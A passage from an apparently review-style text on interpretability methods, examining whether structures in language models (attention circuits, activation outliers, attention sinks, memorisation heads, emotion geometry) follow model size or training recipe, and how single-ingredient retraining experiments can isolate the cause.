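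The clearest test would be to train models with the same data, tokenizer, token budget and seeds, changing only the number of key-value heads. A model with 12 query heads could have 12, six, two or one key-value heads. Training each version at two or more sizes would show whether the effect depends on size. Sharing keys and values removes some weights, so researchers would need to add weights elsewhere or report the small difference in size. If the number of query heads needed for 80% damage fell steadily as sharing increased, that would be strong evidence for Venkatesh's explanation.

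### Three models of one size, four tasks

Another preprint, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026), compares more mechanisms at roughly constant size, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters and 7 billion in total, so it matches the others only by active count. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar web data, while Pythia was trained on the Pile.

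The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, the year task, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding. In variable binding, the model reads that two people each live in a different city and has to recall who lives where. Xu used only words that are a single token in all three tokenizers, which removes one of the problems in the Pythia and Qwen comparison.

For each task, he grouped heads by attention pattern. One group was previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token. Other groups were specific to a task, such as heads that attend to the starting year. He then replaced each group's output with its average and measured the change in accuracy. For many groups, he repeated this with ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

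The table shows the most important group for each task, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Years | Starting-year, −69 | Starting-year, −1, but a smaller logit margin | Previous-token, −6 |
| Sequences | Sequence heads, −38; previous-token, −28 | Sequence heads, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
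| Variable binding | Binding heads, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

On the indirect-object task, the three models depend most on three different groups of heads, even though each prefers the correct name on over 99% of prompts. Models of about the same active size can therefore do the same task equally well while depending on different heads. OLMoE's accuracy is lower, at 58.6%, because it often predicts a word that isn't a name.

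Xu says that no two of the 12 cells have the same main group with the same effect size. This is true as worded, but effect sizes are rarely identical. OLMo and OLMoE look quite similar on variable binding, where previous-token heads matter most in both and the effects differ by only 6 points.

Two of the sequence results are also weak. In OLMo, ablating the selected heads lowered the score by 81 points, but ablating random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, because all the selected heads are in layer 0. In Pythia, the loss was 38 points for the selected heads and an average of 21 for random ones, with a standard deviation of 29.5. Xu's own rule treats a loss of less than about twice the random average as no specific effect. The OLMo result supports the concern about layer 0 in Qwen, since removing almost any heads from the first layer can cause severe damage.

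Xu's results show that choosing heads by attention pattern can select heads that don't help with the task. Ablating Pythia's binding heads raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token, and they seem to interfere with the task. When Xu excluded heads of this type and selected five others, ablating the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where some of the first-token heads contribute to the task. Venkatesh appears to rank induction heads by attention pattern, so Pythia's count of 22 could include heads that have the right pattern but hardly affect the answer.

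### Different weak points or different algorithms?

Xu's findings seem to conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues, who found name-mover heads important throughout Pythia. In Xu's test, ablating five name-mover heads in Pythia 1B improved accuracy by 7 points. But ablating the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

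The two studies may therefore be describing the same circuit. An algorithm with three steps can fail at any of them, and the group of heads whose removal does the most damage may only be the one performing the step with the least backup. Two models could share an algorithm but have backup heads for different steps, which would give them different entries in Xu's table. The table is good evidence that models of similar size have different weak points, but weaker evidence that they use different algorithms.

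The number of heads may also explain some of the differences in effect size. Pythia 1B has eight heads per layer and OLMo 1B has 16, so ablating five heads removes a larger share of Pythia's heads. The difference in head count can't explain why different groups matter most in the two models.

OLMo and OLMoE provide the closest comparison because their data and general design are similar. Previous-token heads matter most on three of four tasks in OLMoE and one of four in OLMo. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build other computations on these heads. The margin is small in one of OLMoE's three cases, the year task, where the loss was 6 points for previous-token heads and 5 for starting-year heads. The models also differ about sevenfold in total parameters, so total size remains a possible explanation.

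Xu measured one finished training run of each model and acknowledges that another seed might give a different result. In his earlier work with a 51M model, changing the seed changed which heads became induction heads. He proposes training a mixture-of-experts model on the Pile to separate architecture from data. A second training run of OLMo would also be useful, because it would show how much the table can change when size and recipe stay the same.

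### Questions to ask about "X, not scale"

1. How many independent recipes have X, and how many lack it? One family on each side isn't enough.

2. Is there a model from another developer that has X but lacks the effect, or that shows the effect without X?

3. What happens along each family's size ladder? "Not scale" requires size effects that are small compared with the effect of X, and a measure that isn't already at its minimum or maximum.

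4. Does the result survive a change of unit? For circuits, this means counting query heads, key-value heads and the share of all heads removed.

5. Did all the models receive the same test items and prompt format? If not, the researcher should swap the formats and see whether the gap moves with them.

6. Does the control remove the same number of heads from the same layer? If random heads do nearly as much damage, the selected ones may not form a circuit for the task.

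7. Has anyone changed X alone and retrained the model? Until then, "these two recipes differ at this size" is usually the strongest claim that the comparison can support.

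## Retraining models with one ingredient changed

To find out which ingredient of a recipe causes a structural difference, a researcher has to change one ingredient and train the model again, because comparing finished models can't isolate the cause. If two runs share their architecture, data and token budget and differ only in one optimiser setting, any structural difference larger than the variation between random seeds comes from that setting.

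### How to set up the experiment

The researcher trains a baseline model, then trains variants from random weights, changing one choice in each. Making the change only in fine-tuning would test whether it can alter a structure that has already formed, not whether it makes the structure form.

Changing one ingredient often means changing another. Halving the size of each attention head removes weights unless the number of heads doubles. A variant may also need a different learning rate to train well, so keeping the baseline's rate favours the baseline.

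The next step is to check that the models predict text about equally well. A structure that forms late in training will be weaker in any variant that learns slowly, even if the changed ingredient has no direct effect on it. Comparing checkpoints with equal prediction error helps, although those checkpoints may come from different points in the learning-rate schedule.

Finally, the researcher repeats the comparison at a larger size. This takes at least four models, with two values of the ingredient at each of two sizes. A large model trained only with the favourable value can show that size doesn't force the structure to appear, but not how much the ingredient matters at that size.

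### A structure that seemed to arrive at 6.7B

The best-documented case began with the problem of rounding a 16-bit model's numbers to 8 bits. This halves the memory the model needs but leaves only 255 evenly spaced levels, and the largest magnitude in a list of numbers sets the spacing. If a token's activations lie between −3.5 and 3.5, the levels are 0.028 apart. If one activation is −58, the spacing grows to 0.46, and every activation smaller than 0.23 in magnitude rounds to zero.

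Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that larger models have activations like this. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose these percentages so that the rule found only one outlier in their smallest model. Setting at most seven outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for random dimensions.

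The table shows six of their ten models.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

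Dettmers and colleagues described a sudden shift between 6B and 6.7B parameters, when outliers spread to every layer. But the 6B model is EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7B model is from Meta's Fairseq family, so the training recipe changes along with the size. Within the Fairseq family, the shift happens somewhere between 2.7B and 6.7B, and without a model between those sizes, we can't tell whether it is sudden.

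The table also shows that Fairseq 1.3B has twice as many outlier dimensions as GPT-2 1.5B, even though it is slightly smaller. Dettmers and colleagues noticed that the number of outliers followed perplexity more closely than model size, and suggested that size was only one of several factors. Their paper already gave a reason, then, to doubt the threshold at 6.7B. But researchers can't vary perplexity directly, because it depends on data, training time and much else.

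### Four choices at 6B

Simple 8-bit rounding badly damages OPT-175B but does little harm to BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model of almost the same size. The two models differ in architecture, data, hardware and optimisation, so comparing them can't show why rounding affects them differently.

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained their own models. They kept the architecture, data, tokenizer and batch size fixed and varied weight decay, dropout, gradient clipping and the 16-bit number format. Weight decay, which they set to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Dropout randomly switches off part of each layer's output during training, and gradient clipping limits the size of any one update. The number format was either bf16 or fp16, and bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes.

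After 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens, they rounded the weights and activations of each 6B variant to 8 bits and measured the average relative change on eight benchmarks. None of the variants in this table used dropout.

| Weight decay | Clipping | Format | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | bf16 | −0.09% |
| 0.001 | No | bf16 | −1.36% |
| 0.1 | Yes | bf16 | +0.32% |
| 0.001 | Yes | bf16 | +0.41% |
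| 0.1 | Yes | fp16 | −0.76% |
| 0.01 | Yes | fp16 | −1.73% |

Without clipping, lowering weight decay from 0.1 to 0.001 increased the loss by 1.27 percentage points. With clipping, the same change made no noticeable difference. The effect of weight decay therefore depends on clipping, and someone who varied weight decay only with clipping on would have concluded that it doesn't matter. Ahmadian and colleagues similarly write that clipping partly counteracts a small weight decay.

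Each variant was trained only once, so the size of the noise is hard to judge. Rounding discards information, so the apparent gains of 0.3 to 0.4% are probably noise, and losses of that size could be too. In the fp16 model with a weight decay of 0.1, about three quarters of the 0.76% loss comes from three fewer correct answers on a benchmark with only 100 questions. The 1.36% loss is more convincing, although nearly half of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

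The evidence on dropout is weaker. Models with dropout of 0 and 0.1 both gained about 0.3% after rounding, while those with 0.4 and 0.8 lost 0.27% and 0.57%. The model with dropout of 0.8 also fails the check for equal quality, because its average score before rounding was 51.2, compared with 65.9 for the model without dropout.

### The interaction with size

Ahmadian and colleagues first tried these experiments at 410M, but rounding did very little damage there, so they moved to 6B. The same recipe choices therefore seem to matter at 6B but hardly at all at 410M. They don't give figures for the 410M variants, so we can't say how large the difference is.

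They then trained models of four sizes to completion with the most favourable settings (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, bf16 and no dropout). The average score after rounding fell by 0.51 points at 410M, 0.49 at 6B and 0.24 at 13B. For the 52B model, they report a drop of 0.24% in one place and 0.26% in another, but their table of results shows the score rising from 77.31 to 77.39. Either way, the change is negligible. In earlier work, OPT-66B had lost about 42% on three of the benchmarks.

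The 52B model is a clear counterexample to the claim that rounding must damage models above 6.7B. But nobody trained a 52B model with the unfavourable settings, and OPT-66B can't substitute for one because it differs in data and other ways. So the effect of these four choices at 52B is unknown. It could be much larger than at 6B, or about the same.

### Rounding loss is an indirect sign of outliers

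Outliers make rounding harder, but rounding loss also depends on the rounding method and on how sensitive the model is to small errors. In tests by Dettmers and colleagues, one rounding method raised the perplexity of the 125M Fairseq model from 25.65 to 35.84, or 40%. The same method raised the 13B model's perplexity by 32%, even though outliers affect all of its layers and only a quarter of the 125M model's. A method that allows for lopsided distributions raised the 125M model's perplexity only to 25.72.

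Ahmadian and colleagues also counted outliers by the original definition and found none in any 6B variant or any fully trained model, including the 52B one. This is direct evidence that such outliers don't have to appear as models get larger. It also counts against the claim that weight decay or number format controls them, because even the variants with large rounding losses had none. Something all these models shared, such as their architecture or data, may have prevented the outliers.

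Another possibility is that a magnitude of 6 is too high a threshold for these models, as Ahmadian and colleagues argue. They lowered it to 4.2, the point at which their 410M model had one outlier. At that threshold, the fp16 model with a weight decay of 0.01, which had the largest rounding loss, had six outliers. Every other 6B variant still had none, including the one that lost 1.36%. A threshold that adjusted to each token's activations gave 55 outliers in the 410M model and seven in the fully trained 6B model, the reverse of the expected size trend. Ahmadian and colleagues report no clear relation between any of these counts and rounding loss.

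Their measurements of the activations fit the rounding results better. Rounding error at the input to one middle layer's attention was 6.9 times as large in an fp16 model as in a bf16 one. The training choices seem to affect how activations spread, even if they don't create outliers by the 2022 rule.

### A measure that works in small models

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, replaced the fixed threshold with a relative measure. For each dimension j, they compute s_j, the root mean square of its activations over many tokens. Then

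kurtosis = average of s_j⁴ / (average of s_j²)²,

with both averages taken over the dimensions. It equals 1 if all dimensions are equally active, and it approaches the layer's width if one dimension dominates. Scaling all the activations up or down leaves it unchanged.

Kurtosis isn't fully comparable between layers of different widths. Suppose one dimension is 20 times as active as each of the others, which are all equally active. Kurtosis is then about 91 in a layer 768 wide but only 33 in one 4,096 wide, because the outlier is a smaller part of the wider layer. He and colleagues mostly use kurtosis to compare variants of one size, and this doesn't affect those comparisons.

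With this measure, they found strong outliers in models of about 130M parameters. The table shows versions of OPT-125M that they trained on books and Wikipedia. "Adjusted settings" means no dropout and a higher learning rate. SOAP is an optimiser that rotates the weights into new coordinates before giving each coordinate its own step size, whereas Adam, the usual optimiser, sets step sizes for the original weights.

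| Architecture | Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard | Adjusted settings | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | Adjusted settings, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |
| Without normalisation layers | Default | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.0 |
| Without normalisation layers | Adjusted settings, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.9 |

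Changing the architecture or the optimiser while keeping model size fixed reduced kurtosis from baselines of 61.4 and 25.6 to about 5 or less. The models with less extreme activations also predicted slightly better before rounding. Good prediction therefore doesn't require outliers, and outliers can appear in models without billions of parameters.

The table also shows that rounding loss is a coarse measure. It separates models with low kurtosis from those with high kurtosis but doesn't rank the high-kurtosis models correctly. The two standard models trained with Adam have quite different kurtosis but similar perplexity after rounding. A third model, with a kurtosis of 43.6, reached a perplexity of 216.

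Removing the normalisation layers required other changes to the model. These layers rescale the activations before each attention or feed-forward step, and training becomes unstable without them. To compensate, He and colleagues scaled down what each step adds to the running activations, and normalised the queries and keys inside attention. Scaling down the additions reduced outliers even in models that kept their normalisation layers, so removing the layers can't explain the whole reduction in outliers.

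The package did carry over to larger models. At 1.2B parameters, the versions with and without normalisation layers both had a perplexity of 13.9. At 7B, average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the modified one, with similar prediction error. The 7B models trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so they show that outliers can form or be avoided early in training. A 1.2B comparison over about 90 billion tokens is stronger evidence that the difference lasts.

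The two retraining studies got different results on dropout. Ahmadian and colleagues found more rounding loss with heavy dropout. In the study by He and colleagues, removing dropout raised both kurtosis and rounding loss in all three architectures tested. The two studies' models differ about fiftyfold in size, but they also differ in data, number format and rounding method, so the disagreement can't be attributed to size. Because of this disagreement, it would be unwise to recommend a general dropout setting for avoiding outliers.

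### Massive activations at 7B

More recent work studies massive activations, extreme values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, usually the first token or a punctuation mark. They overlap with the outliers reported in 2022, but those outliers affected about 75% of token positions in the 6.7B model, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B model with the Llama architecture on 100 billion tokens of web text, then retrained it many times with particular settings changed (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, New York University preprint, 2026). The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads that give the first token more than a set amount of attention.

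| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Twice the training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
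| Gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training error counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than triples. This agrees with the rounding results at 6B, where low weight decay was harmful in the models without clipping. The two models here differ slightly in perplexity, but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold change.

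Normalisation has a larger effect, and Sun and colleagues explain how it works. In a standard transformer, each attention or feed-forward step adds its output to the running activations, and nothing limits the size of that output. In Llama 2 7B, they traced the massive activations to one early feed-forward step. The values then persist through most of the network, until a late step adds nearly equal values of the opposite sign. Normalising each step's output before adding it limits how much an early step can contribute. As this explanation predicts, the retrained model had a much smaller largest activation, 520 instead of 3,818. Its perplexity was also slightly better.

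Sun and colleagues tested a single model size and report one value for each setting, so their experiments can't show whether any of these effects depends on size or how much the values vary between seeds. They cite Ahmadian and colleagues for the statement that outliers become more pronounced as models grow. Ahmadian and colleagues set out to test that view in their 2023 experiments, and their 52B model is evidence against it.

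### What makes attention sinks form

The 7B experiments show that attention sinks and massive activations can each be reduced without reducing the other, although they often occur at the same tokens and researchers have suspected that one causes the other. Extra normalisation removed most of the massive activations and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. Counting training error only at late positions cut the sink ratio by more than two thirds, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Perplexity was about the same or better in both cases, so neither result is a side effect of poor training.

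Attention sinks depend much less on model size than one might expect. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found them even in Pythia 14M. Of the five model families it compared, only Pythia tended to have more obvious sinks in larger models. Llama 2 has sinks in 92.5% of heads at 7B and 91.7% at 13B, which leaves little room for size to add more.

To look for the causes of attention sinks, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, on 5 billion tokens sampled from the Pile. They counted a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeded 30%. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into training. With less training data, the sinks disappeared and the models overfitted. A lower learning rate also weakened the sinks, even with extra training steps to compensate.

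Weight decay had a larger effect at high values.

| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Prediction error on unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |

The first two models are equally good, but their sink ratios differ by only 3 points. That gap alone would be weak evidence, because the runs by Rizwan and colleagues showed that sinks can vary greatly between seeds. The rise to 41.1% at 0.5 is stronger evidence. At 2.0, the model is clearly worse, so the loss of sinks there may only reflect poor training. Sun and colleagues reach a similar view from their 7B models, where settings that harmed training, such as a very low learning rate, also lowered the sink ratio. Any ingredient that slows learning can therefore be mistaken for one that specifically prevents sinks.

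Changes to attention itself provide cleaner evidence. In a standard head, the attention weights over all available tokens must add up to 1, so some tokens receive attention even when none are useful. Gu and colleagues replaced this with a form of attention that has no fixed total, and sinks didn't emerge in models of up to 1B parameters. At 7B, a gate that can shut off a head's output lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% with no change in perplexity. The reduction was this large only when the gate depended on the current activations and acted on each head or each dimension separately. With a fixed gate for each head, the ratio was still 41.3%.

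These results fit the idea that a sink gives a head a way to do nothing. Head size also affects the sink ratio. When Sun and colleagues divided the same total attention width into 512 heads of 8 dimensions instead of 32 heads of 128, the ratio fell to 11.0%. Perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.7, so part of the drop could come from worse training. Larger released models often have larger heads too, which could make the sink ratio seem to rise with parameter count.

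### Changing the training data

The same method works for data. Gu and colleagues changed the amount of text, while Sun and colleagues kept the text the same and changed which positions counted towards the training error. Both changes affected sinks, so two models trained on the same corpus could still differ in structure if their developers used different amounts of it or trained on it differently.

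He et al. ran most of their experiments with 130M-parameter models on CodeParrot, a dataset of computer code, and ran other experiments on books, Wikipedia and educational web pages. They report the same conclusions about outliers on all of these datasets, so outliers are unlikely to need a particular kind of text. But model size and training settings also changed between datasets, so the experiments don't measure how much the kind of text matters. Comparing English with code would require keeping model size and training settings the same.

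A matched test would train an English model and a code model with the same architecture, tokenizer, seeds and number of training tokens. A tokenizer built for English may split code into many more pieces, so the same number of tokens would cover less code. Equal quality is also harder to define, because code is more predictable than prose, and the code model could have a lower prediction error without being better trained. Both models should therefore be run on the same mixed set of test texts. The DataDecide models trained with and without code would allow a milder version of this test without any new training.

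### What small models can predict

The main reason to experiment on small models is that they take less computing time to train. Ahmadian and colleagues needed about 72 hours on 128 TPU cores for a 6B run of 75,000 steps, and about 20 days on 2,048 cores for the 52B model, which is about 107 times as many core-hours. Their settings for the four training choices allow 48 combinations, of which they trained 11 at 6B. Training all 48 at that size would have taken less than half the computing time of the 52B model and would have shown which of the choices interact.

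A university group can run smaller experiments. He and colleagues trained a 1.2B model on 4.2 billion tokens in 24 hours with four A100 graphics processors, and models below 1B on a single processor in about two days. With that much compute, a researcher could also test Venkatesh's claim about grouped-query attention.

How well the small models predict large ones has varied from case to case.

| Ingredient | Result in the small model | Result in the larger model | Did the small model predict it? |
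|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser settings and number format, for rounding loss | Very little loss at 410M | Up to 1.73% loss at 6B | No |
| Removing normalisation layers, for kurtosis | Much lower at 130M | Much lower at 7B | Yes |
| A larger damping term in Adam, for kurtosis | Lower at 125M, with better perplexity | Lower at 7B, but with much slower learning | Only in part |
| Weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0, for sinks | Up 3 points at 60M | Up 12 points at 7B | Direction but not size |

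The comparison failed at 410M because the measure was already close to its minimum, which left little for any choice to change. A team that trained models only at that size would have concluded that these choices don't matter. However, He and colleagues saw large differences at 125M with kurtosis, a more direct measure, in models whose settings encouraged outliers. Before relying on a small model, a researcher should therefore confirm that it has the structure being studied, and use a measure that has room to rise or fall.

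Adam's damping term limits how much the optimizer speeds up learning for weights with small gradients. Raising it seemed to have no downside at 125M parameters. At 7B, it suppressed the outliers but slowed learning considerably. So a small experiment can correctly predict the effect on structure but miss a trade-off, and the larger models would then fail the check for equal quality.

Stopping training early also saves money. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the effect of number format on rounding loss was visible early in training and kept the same direction as the loss grew. That may not hold for other measures. Doubling the training tokens at 7B raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3% but halved the largest activation. Kurtosis can also rise and then fall within a run, as He and colleagues observed.

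A reasonable plan is to screen many ingredients in small models, with several seeds each, and then retrain at a larger size with two values of the most promising ingredient. Both values are needed to measure its effect at that size. With the compute used for the single 52B model, Ahmadian and colleagues could have trained two models at an intermediate size such as 20B, one with a favourable recipe and one with an unfavourable recipe, to measure whether the effect of the recipe keeps growing beyond 6B.

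## Reading the result when structure does not follow size

Researchers often summarise model comparisons by saying that structure "does not track scale", but they use the phrase for at least five different results. The structure may be the same at every size tested, or it may differ between families but hardly within them. It may grow with size in one setting and shrink in another. It may change only up to a certain size, or data may be able to substitute for size. Each result leads to a different conclusion about what we can learn about a large model from a small one.

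### The same pattern at 1B, 12B and 27B

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label for it, such as "political leaders". *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether these labels hold when the same sentence appears in another language or script. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing a word.

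Karne selected features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. A miss means that such a feature was inactive on another version of the sentence. Averaged over four layers, the miss rate was 10.1% for English paraphrases, 15.3% for Russian originals, 22.2% for Serbian in Latin script and 26.1% for Serbian in Cyrillic. The gap between the two scripts grew with depth, from 1.02 times as many misses in Cyrillic as in Latin at layer 16 to 1.35 times as many at layer 53. In Gemma 3 1B and 12B, the miss rates had the same order and the script gap grew similarly with depth.

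Four conditions can be ordered in 24 ways, so if every order were equally likely, both smaller models would match the largest model's order by chance once in 576 times. But the miss rates can change a lot without changing the order, and showing that the rates are the same would take an equivalence test. The autoencoders also have 16,384 features at every model size, with about 10 to 20 active, which could hide a change in how many features a larger model uses.

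Karne's selection rule favours English and Russian, so part of their advantage over Serbian comes from the rule. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem. Karne suggests that the order reflects how common each form is in training text. English accounts for 40 to 45% of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for under 0.3%. If this explanation is right, the order would be a recipe effect shared by the whole family, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data.

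The result for labels covers only Gemma, but a related result that doesn't involve labels also held in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 3 27B, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share 39% of the features that either activates, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

### Different between families, similar within them

A model has memorised a passage if, given 32 tokens of its training text, it can reproduce the next 32 exactly. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, looked for the attention heads that memorisation depends on in six model families with public training data. They replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and checked how the recited passage changed. Averaging the effects over the heads in a layer gives that layer's importance, and the importance of each layer makes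 up the model's profile.

The profiles of different Pythia sizes have an average similarity close to 0.9. Three generations of OLMo also resemble one another, while similarity between other families is lower. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, is the least similar to the rest.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training recipe determines where memorisation happens. But they drew the passages from each family's own training data, so all Pythia models reproduced the same kinds of text and StarCoder reproduced code. The contrast between families could come partly from the passages. Testing two families on passages that both have memorised would separate the two explanations. They also report no similarity between models that differ only in seed. Their printed formula counts the tokens that stay the same after a head is replaced, although they describe a higher score as marking a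 more important head. This is probably an error in the formula, but someone should check the code.

Other measures in the same study do change with size. The share of passages a model has memorised rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. In Pythia 1B, the most important fifth of heads for one kind of text overlaps by 46% on average with the most important fifth for another. In Pythia 12B the overlap is 15%, not far above the 11% expected by chance. So larger Pythia models use similar layers for memorised text but more specialised heads within them.

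### Emotion geometry and inherited weights

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* reports a similar contrast for emotion words. The study averaged each model's activations over short passages about each of 21 emotions, such as "afraid" or "grateful", and subtracted the average over all 21 to get one vector per emotion. It then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to measure how similarly two models arrange the emotions.

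The correlations between instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1.5B to 8B parameters, range from 0.742 to 0.919. The highest is between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which the study describes as trained at different times on different data. The study takes this as a sign that family identity persists across a 2.7-fold difference in size.

However, Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B. If inherited weights explain the similarity, the two Llamas should resemble each other about as closely as a base model and its post-trained version, which also share weights. The two Llamas correlate at 0.919, at the low end of the 0.918 to 0.985 range for base and post-trained pairs, while the other nine pairs of families average about 0.825.

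This fits inheritance, but a shared recipe or distillation from the 8B model could produce the same figure. The study has no other family with two sizes. The Qwen3 1.7B and 8B base models would be a good test because the Qwen Team put them through the same pretraining stages without pruning one from the other. A correlation near 0.92 would show that models in a family can share geometry across sizes without inheriting weights. A correlation near 0.83 would mean the two Qwen models are no more alike than models from different families, and the family result would then depend on a single pruned model.

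The study also reports that some properties follow size closely. For example, anisotropy, the average similarity between activations for unrelated neutral sentences, has a rank correlation of −0.82 with parameter count across all 12 models. These models come from six families, and the trend disappears within Llama. Anisotropy is 0.649 in the 3B base model and 0.642 in the 8B, and it rises from 0.627 to 0.680 in the instruction-tuned versions. The pooled correlation may therefore reflect differences between recipes, although the Llama comparison is poor evidence here too because it uses a pruned pair.

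The smallest family in the study, Gemma 3 1B, doesn't share the common geometry. Its base model correlates at only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. The study calls this representation immature and leaves it out of the main claim. The model's deeper layers also produced invalid numbers at 16-bit precision, so part of the problem may be numerical. Testing another model of similar size, such as Llama 3.2 1B, could show whether small size is enough to cause the low correlation, although a normal result there might again be inherited.

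Extraction settings matter more than any of these differences between models. When the emotion vectors came from text the model generated itself, changing settings such as the number of samples and the layer lowered the correlation between two geometries extracted from the same model to 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of software had little effect, since two extraction tools gave practically identical vectors for Llama 3.2 3B. The high correlations between families therefore apply only to the protocol in which the model reads passages written by someone else.

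### A size effect that changes direction

The table shows how tree-likeness changes with model size in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. Each figure is the change in the final layer from Qwen2.5 1.5B to 7B. A positive number means the distances between a prompt's tokens are less tree-like in the 7B model.

| Prompts | General base models | Mathematics models |
|---|---|---|
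| Mathematics problems | +0.024 | +0.019 |
| Programming problems | +0.021 | +0.093 |
| Pronoun puzzles | −0.022 | +0.039 |
| Questions that invite false answers | −0.051 | +0.031 |

Both sizes have 28 layers, so the comparison mostly tests width. For the general models, the change pooled over all prompts is −0.029, but the simple average of the four rows is −0.007. The pooled figure is more negative because about three quarters of the prompts are in the last two rows. When an effect changes sign, its average depends mainly on the mix of inputs, and an average near zero doesn't mean size has no effect.

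Gaps between models of similar size are larger. Across all prompts, medians range from 0.429 in Llama 3 8B Instruct to 0.633 in Qwen2.5-Math 7B. On programming problems, the general Qwen2.5 7B base model scores 0.676 and the instruction-tuned coding version scores 0.438.

However, these figures are inconsistent with the atlas's own definition of its score. Any four tokens can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances. On a tree, the two largest sums are equal. The atlas defines its score as half the difference between the two largest sums, divided by the greatest distance between any two of the prompt's tokens. This score cannot exceed 0.5, and for the straight-line distances the atlas uses, it cannot exceed about 0.29, the value for the corners of a square. Yet every median in the atlas's comparison of 7B and 8B models is above 0.4, and the medians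 in the middle layers are close to 1.

The software must therefore compute something other than the published formula. If the software only stretches the scale, the signs in the table are still correct. Until somebody checks, the atlas is better as an illustration of a reversal than as evidence for one. The experiments on user pushback described earlier give an example of a reversal in behaviour. Distress became less effective than plain doubt at changing answers in the larger Qwen models but more effective in Llama 8B.

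### A size effect that levels off

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of nine people listening to stories. They gave each language model the same stories as text, then used linear regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the model's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on held-out data, divided by an estimate of the best achievable correlation.

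In Qwen2.5, the 3B and 14B models had the same score to three decimals, and both scored 0.07 higher than the 1.5B model. The reported statistics imply that a 90% interval for the difference between 3B and 14B extends at most about 0.04 in either direction. The two models are therefore equivalent by any margin at least that large, including the 0.07 gain from 1.5B to 3B. The interval accounts for variation between participants but not between training runs.

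The 7B model scored slightly but significantly below both the 3B and the 14B, so the curve isn't a simple rise followed by a plateau. Depth may be the reason. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, while the 1.5B and 7B models each have 28. Because Oota and colleagues report the best layer of each model, the 3B model also has more layers to choose from. Comparing the models at fixed relative depths would show how much of the apparent turning point at 3B comes from selecting the best layer.

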